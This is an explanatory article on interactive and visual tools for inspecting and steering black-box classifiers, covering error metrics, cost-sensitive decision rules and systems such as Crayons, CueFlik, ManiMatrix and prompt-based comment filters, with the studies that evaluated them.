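# Interactive and visual tools for inspecting black-box classifiers and steering them with human feedback

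## What does it mean to inspect a black-box classifier and to steer it?

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A junk-mail filter sorts messages into junk and normal, and a handwriting recogniser assigns each drawn digit to one of ten classes. Programmers rarely write a classifier's rules by hand. Instead, they run a learning algorithm that derives the rules from examples. The resulting classifier may work well, yet its owner may have little idea why it makes mistakes or how to stop them. From about 2000, researchers, many of them in human-computer interaction (HCI, the study of how people use computers), built graphical tools to address this problem. Some let people examine a classifier's predictions and errors, while others let them change the predictions by giving feedback, without writing an algorithm.

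### How a classifier comes about

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier as a function *b* that takes the features of an example and returns a label. A feature is a property of the input in a form a computer can use. For an email, the features might be the number of links, the number of times "account" occurs, and whether the recipient has ever written to the sender. A label is the name of a class. To train a classifier, we give a learning algorithm examples with their correct labels, and it returns the function *b*.

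Choosing features takes knowledge of the subject more than knowledge of algorithms. *Lowering the Barrier to Applying Machine Learning* (Patel, 2012) gives the example of a program that sorts news stories by topic. The people and places in sports articles differ from those in politics articles, so a count of each proper noun is a useful feature.

Most classifiers compute a prediction score for each class, often a probability, and a decision rule then turns the scores into a label. The simplest rule picks the class with the highest score. With two classes, this amounts to a threshold of 0.5, so a junk mail filter removes every message whose junk score exceeds 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.9 makes the filter remove fewer messages, so it lets more junk through but loses less normal mail.

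A classifier can fit its training examples perfectly and still fail on new ones. If the only five training messages that mention Lisbon happen to be junk, a flexible algorithm may produce a model that treats the word as a sign of junk. Fitting accidents of the training data that do not recur elsewhere is called overfitting. To detect it, developers test the model on labelled examples held out of training and tuning. When examples are scarce, they often use cross-validation, which splits the data into several parts, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats until every part has been used for testing. Both methods give a fair estimate only if the held-out examples differ from the training examples in the ways that future cases will.

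### Counting the errors

Two filters, A and B, each classify the same 100 held-out emails, 30 junk and 70 normal. A confusion matrix counts the examples by true class (rows) and predicted class (columns). Here are the two filters' matrices side by side.

| True class | A predicts junk | A predicts normal | B predicts junk | B predicts normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk (30) | 28 | 2 | 21 | 9 |
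| Normal (70) | 8 | 62 | 1 | 69 |

Accuracy is the share of all examples that a classifier labels correctly. Filter A gets 28 + 62 = 90 messages right and filter B gets 21 + 69 = 90, so both have an accuracy of 90%. Precision is the share of messages labelled junk that are junk, which is 28 of 36 (0.78) for A and 21 of 22 (0.95) for B. Recall is the share of junk messages that the filter catches, which is 28 of 30 (0.93) for A and 21 of 30 (0.70) for B. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low whenever either is low. It is 0.85 for A and 0.81 for B.

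Most mailbox owners would prefer B, because A throws away eight normal messages and B throws away one. Yet the two filters have the same accuracy, and A has a slightly higher F1. Kapoor, Lee and colleagues (2010) note in *Interactive Optimization for Steering Machine Classification* that letting junk mail through is usually less harmful than losing a regular email. If a lost message is ten times as bad as a surviving piece of junk, A's errors add up to 8 × 10 + 2 = 82 units of harm and B's to 1 × 10 + 9 = 19.

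The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes a filter's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of junk caught against the share of normal mail lost as the threshold moves, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a random junk message scores higher than a random normal one. Filters A and B would have the same AUC if they were the same model with two different thresholds, which they could be.

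### Two senses of "black box"

In one sense, a black box is a model whose workings people cannot see or follow. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or a company may keep it secret. COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, may be a black box only for the second reason. It is a secret commercial product, but *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports that its documentation suggests it is not especially complicated.

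In the other sense, a model is a black box when a tool only supplies its inputs and records its outputs. Even a small decision tree, whose yes-or-no questions fit on one page, is a black box to such a tool. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) recommends treating every model this way, so that developers can use any kind of model the task requires.

Black-box methods have the practical advantage of being general. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems, points out that an auditor can keep using the same black-box test after developers change a model's architecture, as long as the types of input and output stay the same. But black-box methods limit what a person can conclude. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors can scrutinise a system much more closely if they also have access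 to its internal workings, its documentation and details of its development.

Rudin's discussion of COMPAS shows one way outputs can mislead. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce many predictions of a model that does not. Rudin would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations". The objection is strongest when the investigator has only a fixed list of past decisions, because someone who can query the classifier at will can change one input, hold the others constant and watch the output. Guidotti and colleagues noted in 2018 that too little had been written about the difference between these two kinds of access for their survey to address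 it.

### Inspection and steering

Guidotti and colleagues define the "black box inspection problem" as finding a function that takes a classifier and a dataset and returns a visual representation of the classifier's behaviour. Inspection does not change the classifier. Steering takes a classifier and a person's feedback and returns a classifier that makes different predictions, because either the model or the rule that turns its scores into labels has changed.

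People often alternate between inspecting a classifier and steering it, but each can occur alone. An outside auditor may inspect a model without being able to change it, and an email user may click "not junk" for years without ever looking at the filter's pattern of errors. Showing that a tool works also requires different evidence for each activity. An inspection tool works if its users form true beliefs about the model, such as where it fails, while a steering tool works if the new classifier does better on held-out data or comes closer to what its user wanted.

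Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, likewise assign steering and inspection to separate parts of an interface, one for giving feedback and one for judging the model as a whole. They add a third part for reviewing single examples and a fourth for deciding whether further work is worthwhile. They include the fourth because a user who watches only the accuracy figure is likely to overfit the model to the data at hand.

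### Where a person's feedback can enter

Suppose the filter gives a genuine message from the recipient's bank a junk score of 0.8, mainly because the message contains the word "account". The recipient could respond in several ways, some with wider effects than others.

The most familiar response is to correct the label, which is called instance feedback. The person marks the message as normal, the message is added to the training set, and the learning algorithm runs again. Crayons, an early system of this kind, let people label parts of an image by painting on them. The effect of a single label is hard to predict. In a large training set it may change nothing, and Dudley and Kristensson cite research in which users had to label many examples before they could notice any difference.

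The recipient could instead state how bad each kind of error is. Suppose losing a normal message is ten times as bad as letting junk through, and *p* is the probability that a message is junk. Removing the message is then the better choice only when *p* exceeds 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 10/11, about 0.91. The bank's message, at 0.8, returns to the inbox, along with every other message that scores between 0.5 and 0.91, including real junk. Only the threshold has moved, so the model needs no retraining. Kapoor and colleagues' ManiMatrix system lets people express such preferences by clicking on the cells of a confusion matrix.

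Feedback can also address the reasons for a prediction. The recipient might say that "account" should not count as a sign of junk. This feature feedback affects every message that contains the word. People seem to offer it readily. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), a review of research on the users of learning systems, describes a 2007 study by Stumpf and colleagues. They showed people paper mock-ups of an email classifier's explanations and invited free-form corrections. Participants gave about 500 pieces of feedback, in which they proposed new features, changed the importance of existing ones and altered what information the program should extract from the text. Paper mock-ups can show what feedback people want to give, but not whether a classifier would improve if it used all of it.

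Finally, a person can choose among models or combine them. EnsembleMatrix, which Talbot and colleagues published in 2009, shows the confusion matrix of a combined group of classifiers and lets the user adjust each one's weight. Amershi and colleagues report that in one hour-long session, participants ranging from novices to experts produced combinations about as good as the best published ones for the same dataset.

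### Why researchers wanted such tools

HCI researchers had reason to want easier access to machine learning, because they were working on classification problems such as recognising gestures, handwriting and speech, or judging from sensors whether someone was too busy to be interrupted. Yet *Where do machine learning and human-computer interaction meet?*, published in 1997, reports a survey of 112 HCI professionals and academics in which only about a third had used machine learning in their work. The paper attributes the low uptake to misperceptions about machine learning, ignorance of its potential and a shortage of concrete case studies. Kapoor and colleagues still cited the figure as recent in 2010, but it is better evidence about the 1990s than about the period when most of these tools appeared.

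For *Examining Difficulties Software Developers Encounter in the Adoption of Statistical Machine Learning* (2008), Patel, Fogarty and colleagues interviewed eleven researchers who had built applications with machine learning. In a laboratory study, they then watched ten graduate students, all with some classroom exposure to the subject, spend about four hours building a recogniser for handwritten digits. A companion paper, *Investigating Statistical Machine Learning As A Tool For Software Development* (2008), groups the difficulties into three kinds: working in an iterative and exploratory way, understanding how the data relate to the behaviour of the algorithm, and evaluating performance in the context of an application. Patel's later dissertation gives the details.

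The difficulty of iterating showed in how participants divided their time. One of the most successful kept moving between collecting digits, revising features, trying algorithms and testing, and reached 84.7% accuracy on new digits. Another spent nearly all of the first two hours on features and had one of the weakest models at the halfway point. That model had lacked data. It improved noticeably once the researchers provided 200 more examples, although the participant had not significantly changed the features or the algorithm.

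One interviewee's experience shows how hard it can be to understand a classifier. The researcher had believed for several months that a classifier of online forum posts worked well, because its test results were high. The researcher then looked at the data and found that a surge of spam had coincided with the event of interest, and that the classifier was detecting the spam. Performance fell once the spam-related features were gone. Experts told Patel that newcomers tend to treat learning algorithms as black boxes that take in data and return an accurate model.

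All ten laboratory participants overestimated their final model's accuracy on 2,000 new digits from 20 other people, by an average of 11 percentage points. In the worst case, a participant measured 98.0% accuracy and stopped work early, but the model scored 75.3% on the new digits. The participants had used cross-validation with a random split, which put the same person's handwriting into both the training and the test parts. A sound test would have held out all of one writer's digits at a time. One participant began to do this but gave up because the random split was easier in the software.

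The study covered only ten students and one task, so it cannot establish how common these errors were among developers. The students were also programmers, and Patel had restricted the study to people with some training after those without any made very little progress in early trials. Patel concluded that the main barriers were poor understanding of the process of applying the algorithms and weak tools for it, and that poor understanding of the algorithms themselves mattered less.

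People who could not program depended on specialists, which made the process slow. In their review, Amershi and colleagues describe a project in which machine learning practitioners worked with biochemists to cluster proteins by structure, which means grouping them without labels given in advance. The practitioners computed a grouping and called a meeting, where the biochemists objected that two proteins did not belong together or that some cluster was too small. The practitioners then adjusted the parameters, recomputed and arranged the next meeting. Frustrated with this routine, Caruana and colleagues developed algorithms meant to let people look through many alternative groupings and add their own constraints in one sitting. The account comes from a talk by the project's leader, and the review gives no measurement of the time saved.

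Amershi and colleagues use the case to introduce interactive machine learning, in which a person sees the model's output, corrects it and sees the effect at once. In conventional development, an expert may change the data, features and algorithm between versions, and the new model can differ drastically from the old. In interactive machine learning, each update affects one aspect of the model and changes it only a little, so a user with no training in the subject can improve the model by trial and error with little effort. Because the user's next correction depends on what the model has just displayed, and the next model depends on that correction, testing the algorithm alone on labels fixed in advance cannot establish how well the user and the algorithm will work together.

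## How did people first train classifiers by correcting their output?

With one of the earliest of these tools, described by Ware, Frank and colleagues (2001) in *Interactive machine learning*, users built the whole classifier themselves instead of only correcting it. Usually, a domain expert just prepared the data and a learning algorithm did the rest.

### Drawing a decision tree

Their users built decision trees. An algorithm that learns such a tree looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates the classes, splits the training examples by the answer, and repeats this within each group. In Ware's *userClassifier*, the version of the tool included in the free machine learning package Weka, a person chooses the questions by eye.

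In a demonstration from the University of Waikato's course on Weka, the user builds a decision tree to classify patches of images as textures such as brick, sky and foliage. Each patch is described by measures such as hue, saturation and line density. One panel shows the tree so far, and the other shows a scatterplot of the patches. The user picks two attributes as the axes, looks for a region that holds mostly one class, and draws a polygon around it. Points inside the polygon go down one branch and points outside go down the other. The user can then split either branch with a new pair of attributes, or let a learning algorithm finish it.

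Ware and colleagues found that people who were not experts on the data could often draw trees that were competitive with those of the best algorithms of the day. Users did well when a few attributes supported good predictions, but standard algorithms did better when the class depended on interactions among many attributes. This is probably because a scatterplot shows only two attributes at a time. If hue separates sky from water only in patches with a certain brightness and texture, no single pair of axes shows a cluster to draw around. On one artificial dataset, a user with domain knowledge beat the automatic methods by a wide margin, which proves that such cases can exist but not how common they are.

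There is little evidence from users. *Constructing Explainable Classifiers from the Start* (2022) reports that the original study had five participants, and describes a later evaluation with 50 students who had studied machine learning and decision trees for seven weeks. That evaluation confirmed several weaknesses. Users saw only two attributes at a time, the small bars meant to help them choose attributes were hard to read, the tool never suggested a split, and the tree disappeared from view while they were drawing. The 2022 paper promotes a rival tool, which may bias its account, but these weaknesses are clear from the original tool's design.

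In a working paper also called *Interactive machine learning*, Ware, Frank and colleagues (2000) had named a "symbiosis" of user and algorithm as the next challenge. In a system that appeared two years after the journal article, the person instead supplied examples and corrections, and the algorithm chose the attributes.

### Painting pixels with Crayons

Fails and Olsen (2003), in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, presented Crayons, a tool for designers who wanted to use a camera as an input device, for example to track a hand or the spot of a laser pointer. This requires a classifier that labels each pixel as part of the tracked object or not. Anyone can point to a laser's red spot in a picture, but it is harder to write a program that finds it, because the laser overloads the camera, other objects may be red and cheap cameras produce noisy images. In Fails and Olsen's experience,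 adjusting a hand-written classifier could take weeks or months.

A Crayons user first collects images of the situations in which the interface will run, then defines the classes. Each class is a "crayon" with a name and a colour. For a hand tracker, the user might make a pink crayon for skin and a dark blue one for background, and scribble a little of each on the first image. Each painted pixel becomes a labelled training example. Unpainted pixels have a transparent label called "Nothing", which the user can also paint with to erase.

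Crayons then trains a classifier on the painted pixels and applies it to every pixel in the image. It overlays the user's paint and the classifier's output, in the same colours, on the photograph, and the user can adjust the transparency of both. Faint output leaves the hand and the paint easy to see, while opaque output hides the hand but makes stray specks of pink in the background stand out.

The user paints over the mistakes and trains again, a cycle that Fails and Olsen call "paint, view, correct". In their hand-tracking example, the first classifier labelled too much of the hand as background. The user painted more of the hand as skin, and the second classifier found most of the hand but also labelled some of the background as skin. One more round of painting fixed most of that. When the first image looks right, the user moves on to the next and corrects any mistakes there. Any Java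 program can load the finished classifier.

### Why training had to take one to three seconds

Fails and Olsen wanted each round of training to take one to three seconds, because users can't work interactively if they wait minutes to see the result of a brushstroke. But an image of 320 by 240 pixels has 76,800 pixels, so twenty images could yield over a million training examples. In practice the number stayed around 100,000, since people painted only what needed correcting. The finished classifier also had to process a whole image in under a quarter of a second to keep up with a moving hand.

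Designers could not be expected to know which features matter, so Crayons computes about 175 for every pixel and lets the algorithm select among them. It starts with the pixel's red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness, and adds the same six values for the eight neighbouring pixels. It then sums each value over nine blocks of 3 × 3 pixels, nine blocks of 9 × 9, and one block of 27 × 27. In each set of nine, one block is centred on the pixel and the other eight surround it. That makes 9 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 28 numbers for each of the six values, or 168, close to the total that Fails and Olsen give.

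Crayons builds an integral image because adding up 729 pixels afresh for every pixel in the image would be slow. An integral image is a table in which each entry holds the sum of all pixels above and to the left of a point, so the sum over a rectangle of any size takes four lookups. With these sums, a tree can test whether a small area is bright and its surroundings dark. This lets it imitate the spot detectors, edge detectors and noise filters that a programmer would otherwise design by hand.

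Fails and Olsen considered several learning algorithms. Neural networks classify quickly once trained, but they took far too long to train on 2003 hardware. The nearest-neighbour method gives a new pixel the class of the most similar training pixel. It needs almost no training, but it gives irrelevant features the same weight as relevant ones, and its classification time grows with the number of training examples. Boosting, which combines many simple classifiers, selects features well but also trained too slowly.

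Decision trees suited the task because the algorithm selects features as it builds the tree. For each feature, it looks for the threshold that best divides the examples into two purer groups, then splits on the feature with the best result. The Gini index, a common measure of impurity, is one minus the sum of the squared class proportions. A set that is half skin and half background scores 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. If a threshold on hue divides it into two equal groups, one 90% skin and the other 90% background, each group scores 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. A feature that doesn't separate skin from background leaves the score at 0.5, so the tree never uses it. Fails and Olsen expected between three and fifteen features to matter for any one problem.

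Testing every possible threshold was still too slow, so Crayons tests only those in the middle 20% of each feature's values. Each split then divides the examples into two roughly equal groups, and a tree for 100,000 examples is about 17 questions deep. Fails and Olsen concede that such a tree learns less well than one built more carefully, but they argue that designers make up the difference by correcting it faster.

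### What the timing study measured

Fails and Olsen tested Crayons on four problems they had previously solved by ordinary programming. They classified every pixel of a set of training images by hand. Five people with brief training then used Crayons until their classifier matched the hand classification on 98% of pixels. The times are in minutes and seconds.

| Problem | Fastest | Slowest | Average |
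|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 3:28 | 7:00 | 5:20 |
| Paper cards on a table | 1:25 | 3:35 | 2:30 |
| Robot car on a carpet | 0:27 | 1:28 | 1:02 |
| Laser spot | 0:11 | 1:56 | 0:39 |

Everyone finished every problem within seven minutes. People who painted a little, trained the classifier and then corrected it were faster than those who painted large areas before looking at the result. Those who tried to outguess the algorithm were slower. Four of the five said they mainly watched which areas the classifier got right and wrong, as Fails and Olsen had hoped.

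The study supports the claim that novices can produce a fitting classifier in minutes, but the 98% figure measures agreement only on the images that people were painting, not how well the classifier would do on new ones. High agreement is also easy to reach when the object is small. If a laser spot covers less than 2% of the image (1,536 pixels), a classifier that labels every pixel as background already agrees with the hand classification on more than 98% of them, which may explain the 11-second record. Fails and Olsen estimated that Crayons was at least a thousand times faster than programming by hand, but they based the hand-programming time on their own experience and did not time anyone doing it.

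### When fast correction is enough

Fails and Olsen justified their neglect of new data by arguing that a classifier in an interactive session only has to reflect the intent the designer has expressed in examples, because the designer can paint a correction wherever it goes wrong. Conventional machine learning, by contrast, values classifiers that generalise from few examples.

The argument is fairly strong for pixels. The designer can check tens of thousands of predictions with a glance at the output layer, correct hundreds with a stroke, and tell without doubt which pixels are skin. Few other tasks are this easy to check and correct. The owner of a mailbox cannot review 76,800 predictions at once, because an error in an email filter shows up only when somebody reads the message.

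The argument also holds only if the training images cover the conditions in which the classifier will run. Fails and Olsen advised designers of a skin tracker to include a variety of skin colours, and designers whose interfaces had to work in different lighting to include images taken in each kind. If a classifier fails in the evening, a designer who sees the failure can add an image to repair it. If it runs unattended in other people's homes, it has to generalise after all, and the designer can check this only with images that were not painted for training. Patel's students made a similar mistake with a more conventional method. They overrated their digit recognisers because the same person's handwriting appeared in both the training and test data.

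Fails and Olsen suggest that after a session ends, a slower algorithm could train a more robust classifier overnight, using the painted pixels and the output the user has approved. The quick tree would then serve mainly to help people find good training examples. Even with better examples, Crayons would still ignore motion, and it could not recognise the shape of a hand gesture because its features describe colour in small areas.

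### Teaching an image search by example

CueFlik applied the same cycle to a task in which people cannot see all the output at once. A web search for "stereo" returns many kinds of image, and no search company can provide a filter for every distinction people might want, as Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues explain in *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (2009). In CueFlik, a person who wants product photos marks some results as product photos and others as not. The system re-ranks the results, and the person adds examples until the ranking looks right. The person can then apply the learned concept to other searches, such as "phone" or "car".

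CueFlik uses the nearest-neighbour method that Crayons had rejected, but it learns what "near" should mean. It compares two images by their hue, saturation, brightness, edges, overall shape and texture, and the distance *D* between them is a weighted sum of these comparisons. After each new example, CueFlik chooses the weights that minimise

Σ *D*(*i*, *j*) over pairs of positive examples + Σ *D*(*i*, *j*) over pairs of negative examples + Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(−*D*(*i*, *j*)) over all examples.

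The first two terms are small when examples of the same class lie close together, and the third is small when examples in general lie far apart. If someone's product photos all have bright white backgrounds but show objects of many shapes, CueFlik should give brightness more weight and shape less. It then ranks each image by its distance to the nearest positive example, divided by the sum of its distances to the nearest positive and nearest negative examples. An image at distance 1 from the nearest positive and 3 from the nearest negative scores 1/4, so it ranks above an image with equal distances, which scores 1/2.

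When a search returns around a thousand images, active learning lets the algorithm choose which ones the person sees. It selects the unlabelled examples whose labels should be most informative, most often by uncertainty sampling, which picks those with prediction scores nearest the boundary between the classes. In favourable cases, this greatly reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose 1,000 messages are sorted by number of links, and all those above some unknown point are junk. An algorithm that always requests the label of the middle message in the remaining range can find that point with about ten labels, while random labelling would take hundreds.

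That calculation assumes that the person answers every query correctly, but people often find examples near the boundary hardest to judge. Uncertainty sampling also misses confident mistakes. If a junk filter gives the bank's messages a junk score of 0.99, the method never selects them for labeling, though the mailbox's owner may notice that a statement is missing. A person who chooses the examples can supply that knowledge, but may label many near-duplicates from which the algorithm learns little.

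*Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2011) summarises three experiments on this problem. The first, published in 2008, compared a ranked list of all the images with a split display of only the best and worst matches. People using the split display trained significantly better concepts, in less time and with fewer examples. Adding images chosen by active learning made no significant difference with either display. The researchers suspected that the full list drew people's attention to doubtful images in the middle, and that as people kept correcting small inconsistencies there, CueFlik began to learn irrelevant details.

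The best and worst matches closely resemble images that the person has already labelled, so labelling them adds little information. For the 2009 experiment, Amershi and colleagues therefore designed overviews, in which the algorithm selects a varied set of images and the person decides which to label. One method repeatedly picks the image that is least like those already selected and most like those still left out. Another finds the main ways in which the images vary and shows a range of images along each. Twenty people trained ten concepts each, two with each of five interfaces, in at most four minutes per concept. The researchers measured the average rank of ten target images that participants had on paper but could not see in the results, so a lower number is better.

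The targets finished at a better average rank with the overviews (178) than with the best and worst matches (223), though people spent slightly longer with the overviews (197 seconds against 176). The overviews also gave a better average rank, 128 against 149, for the best concept that each person reached at any point, and the time taken to reach that concept did not differ significantly.

The gap between 128 and 178 shows that people kept training after their concept had peaked and made it worse. This happened with every interface. One participant noticed that a concept would start well, "but as I kept going it did worse". In a third experiment, published in 2010, the researchers added undo and a history of earlier models. Participants used these features in 68% of the tasks that offered them and ended with better models in the same amount of time. When shown a plot of estimated accuracy,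 people spent longer trying to raise the estimate, but their concepts were no better.

### Labels, rules and prompts

A person can now create a classifier by describing a class to a language model in ordinary words, without labelling any examples. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024, for CHI 2025) compared this approach with two older ones. In the study, 37 people with no programming experience imagined running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had been flooded with comments. Each person marked 100 real comments as "keep" or "remove" to create a test set, then spent 15 minutes with each of three systems, in random order.

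In the first system, people labelled comments chosen by uncertainty sampling, and a simple statistical model learned from the labels. In the second, they wrote rules that removed comments containing certain words or phrases, and a language model suggested synonyms. In the third, they described unwanted comments to a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and could add examples. The table gives the average differences between the final classifiers, with an asterisk marking those that were statistically significant.

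| Comparison | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus labels | −0.003 | +0.074 | +0.205* | +0.141* |
| Prompts minus rules | +0.001 | −0.023 | +0.232* | +0.105* |
| Rules minus labels | −0.004 | +0.097* | −0.027 | +0.036 |

Prompts had the highest F1 because they caught more of the unwanted comments, but accuracy was the same for prompts, labels and rules. An average test set held 35 unwanted comments, and prompts caught about seven more of them than labels did. Since accuracy was equal, prompts must also have removed about seven more comments that the person wanted to keep. Someone who hates losing friendly comments might reasonably prefer rules.

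People also improved quickly with prompts, reaching 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average. After that, they made fewer changes and improved little. The other two systems started lower but were still improving when time ran out, so a longer session might have narrowed the gap. The clock also stopped while people waited for the computer, which favoured the slower systems.

For a comparison with Crayons, the more important limitation is that the labelling condition left out the "view" step. People in pilot studies had found it confusing to see the model's predictions while labelling, so Wang and colleagues hid them. Users of rules and prompts could see how each change affected sample comments, while users of labels could not see the effect of their work until the end. The experiment therefore shows that prompts beat active learning without feedback, but not how they would compare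 with a cycle of painting and correcting. The language model is also several generations old, so the size of the differences is a poor guide to current systems.

Participants' opinions of the three methods may stay relevant longer than the scores. They found labelling easiest when they could recognise an unwanted comment but not describe it, and they rated labelling less mentally demanding and less frustrating than writing rules or prompts. They favoured rules for a specific topic or event, and prompts for preferences that were general but clear. They showed no significant overall preference for which system they would use in real life. Many also used prompts like the older methods, by listing forbidden words or pasting in misclassified comments as examples. But one participant complained that the model would not remove a comment that had been copied directly into the prompt.

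The same group then combined the methods in *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025). A person describes a filter and labels 20 comments. The system classifies each comment five times and selects those with inconsistent results for labelling, which is a new form of active learning. To refine the filter, the person picks an important mistake, or a pattern the system has found among several mistakes, and can explain what went wrong, giving feedback on the classifier's reasons as well as its answers. A language model then proposes small edits to a list of criteria, and the person chooses one.

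The team tested *Promptimizer* with 16 social media users against an automatic method that rewrote the prompt from their labels alone. All 16 preferred to refine the filter themselves, and they rated the result as easier to understand and more accurate. But on 100 test comments per person, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other on accuracy and on F1. The published table appears to swap these two columns, since its F1 figures exceed the average of precision and recall, which is impossible. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants may have fixed the errors they cared about most, which a small test set would not reveal. They also acknowledge that a few memorable examples or pride in their own effort may have swayed the participants.

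Other recent work uses borderline examples to teach the user. *Agile Deliberation* (2025) describes a tool for people who have not fully worked out what an image class should include, and who often revise it as they label. The tool breaks the initial idea into narrower ones, then shows borderline images so that the user can decide what belongs in the class. In 18 sessions of 90 minutes each, the resulting classifiers had F1 scores 7.5% higher than those from automated methods of breaking down the class, and more than 3% higher than those from manual deliberation. A borderline image may therefore be worth showing even if its label does little to improve the classifier, provided that the interface helps the user think about it.

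*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) replaces much of the labelling with a conversation. GPT-5 interviews people about what they want to see and builds a feed from their answers. Participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions or pasted them in as their own answers, which saved typing but made it harder to tell whose preferences the feed reflects. Rating the posts takes several minutes, mostly because the language model first checks every post for relevance. The paper proposes a faster search method for the relevance check and smaller models, tuned to each user's preferences, for the ranking. The system as built takes far longer than the three seconds that Fails and Olsen allowed for a brushstroke, which is too slow for people to adjust a feed while they read it.

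## How can a person steer a classifier through its table of errors?

With Crayons and CueFlik, people steered a classifier by adding labelled examples. They can also steer one without changing the examples, by adjusting how it turns its prediction scores into labels. ManiMatrix, which Kapoor and colleagues built in 2010, lets people do this through a confusion matrix. The user clicks on a count that seems too high or too low, and the program relabels the cases to change that count. The method comes from decision theory and gives each possible error a weight based on how serious it is.

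### Choosing the label with the lowest risk

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule behind the junk filter's threshold of 0.91. A classifier should predict the class with the lowest expected cost, even if another class is more likely.

ManiMatrix applies this rule to any number of classes. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a case belongs to class *i*, and let Costᵢⱼ be the cost of labelling it *j* when its true class is *i*. The risk of label *j* is

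Riskⱼ = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ · Costᵢⱼ

and the classifier chooses the label with the lowest risk. In their patent on the method, Kapoor, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Interactive Optimization of the Behavior of a System*, start with a cost of 0 for every correct label and 1 for every error. The risk of a label is then one minus its probability, so the rule picks the most probable class.

Suppose a classifier sorts days into sunny, cloudy and rainy for someone planning a party. The table shows two days, one actually cloudy and one actually rainy, as the penalty for calling a cloudy day rainy rises from 1 to 1.5.

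| | Sunny | Cloudy | Rainy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy day, probabilities | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | |
| Risks, all errors cost 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.55 | Rainy |
| Risks, cloudy called rainy costs 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.725 | Cloudy |
| Rainy day, probabilities | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.48 | |
| Risks, all errors cost 1 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.52 | Rainy |
| Risks, cloudy called rainy costs 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.73 | Cloudy |

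The higher cost raises the risk of labeling the cloudy day "rainy" to 0.20 × 1 + 0.35 × 1.5 = 0.725, so the classifier now correctly labels that day "cloudy". But it also labels the rainy day "cloudy", which is a new error. No value of this cost would correct the cloudy day without mislabeling the rainy one, because the rainy day's label switches at 1.14 and the cloudy day's only at 1.29.

Changing a different cost does separate the two days. If calling a sunny day cloudy costs 0.45 instead of 1, and every other error still costs 1, the cloudy day's risks are 0.54 for "cloudy" and 0.55 for "rainy". The rainy day's risks are 0.525 and 0.52, so both days get the right label. Few people would think to change that cell, and the change would also affect days that really are sunny.

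### Why costs are hard to set by hand

A problem with *c* classes has *c*² costs, so six classes need 36. Kapoor and colleagues add that the costs interact with the model in ways that even experts often cannot predict. A business can sometimes work out its costs from profits and losses, but a misread gesture may cause a moment of annoyance, which has no obvious monetary value.

Even a small cost table can contain mistakes. Elkan found one in the table that came with a set of German loan applications. The table lists a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for the other two outcomes. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whatever the applicant would have done, so both refusals should cost the same. Suppose the bank gains 1 on each loan that is repaid and loses 5 on each default. If it lends to one customer who repays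 and one who defaults, and refuses one of each kind, it loses 4 overall. If it lends to four customers who repay, it gains 4. The difference between these results is 8, but the table gives 6.

This mistake distorts the totals but doesn't change any decision. Adding a constant to all the costs for one true class raises the risk of every label by the same amount, so the same label still has the lowest risk. Multiplying the whole table by a positive number doesn't change the decisions either. A cost table therefore has fewer effective settings than cells. Elkan shows that with two classes only one number matters, the threshold. The same reasoning gives five settings for three classes and 29 for six.

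Perello Nieto points out in *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making* that using a single table also assumes every error of a given kind costs the same. Card fraud breaks this assumption because approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment.

The rule also depends on accurate probabilities, and *Class Probability Estimation and Cost-Sensitive Classification Decisions* reports that classifiers' estimates are often inaccurate. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class. Its probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1, though it usually ranks examples in the right order. For such a model, Elkan recommends finding the threshold by experiment instead of calculating it from the costs. ManiMatrix lets users do much the same for many classes at once. Because they judge the resulting counts, they can get the balance of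 errors they want even if the probabilities are inaccurate.

### From a click to new costs

When the pointer is over a cell of the confusion matrix, ManiMatrix shows an up arrow and a down arrow. The user clicks an arrow to request one more or one fewer case in that cell, or holds the button to repeat the request. ManiMatrix then recomputes all the labels and shades the cells that changed, green for an increase and red for a decrease, with stronger colour for larger changes.

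Each row's total stays the same, because relabelling a case does not change its true class. If one cloudy day leaves the "rainy" column, it has to move to "cloudy" or "sunny". A user who prefers one of these can hold the Control key and click an arrow in another cell to set a direction lock, for example to encourage the number of correctly labelled cloudy days to rise. The lock is only a hint, while an ordinary click requires the cell's count to change by exactly one.

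To find suitable costs, ManiMatrix first describes the current state of each case as a list of numbers, one per class, that add up to one:

*o*ⱼ = exp(−Riskⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−Riskₖ)

This formula, called a softmax, gives the largest number to the label with the lowest risk. The numbers change smoothly with the costs, while the label jumps from one class to another. The program can therefore use the numbers to calculate which small adjustments would help.

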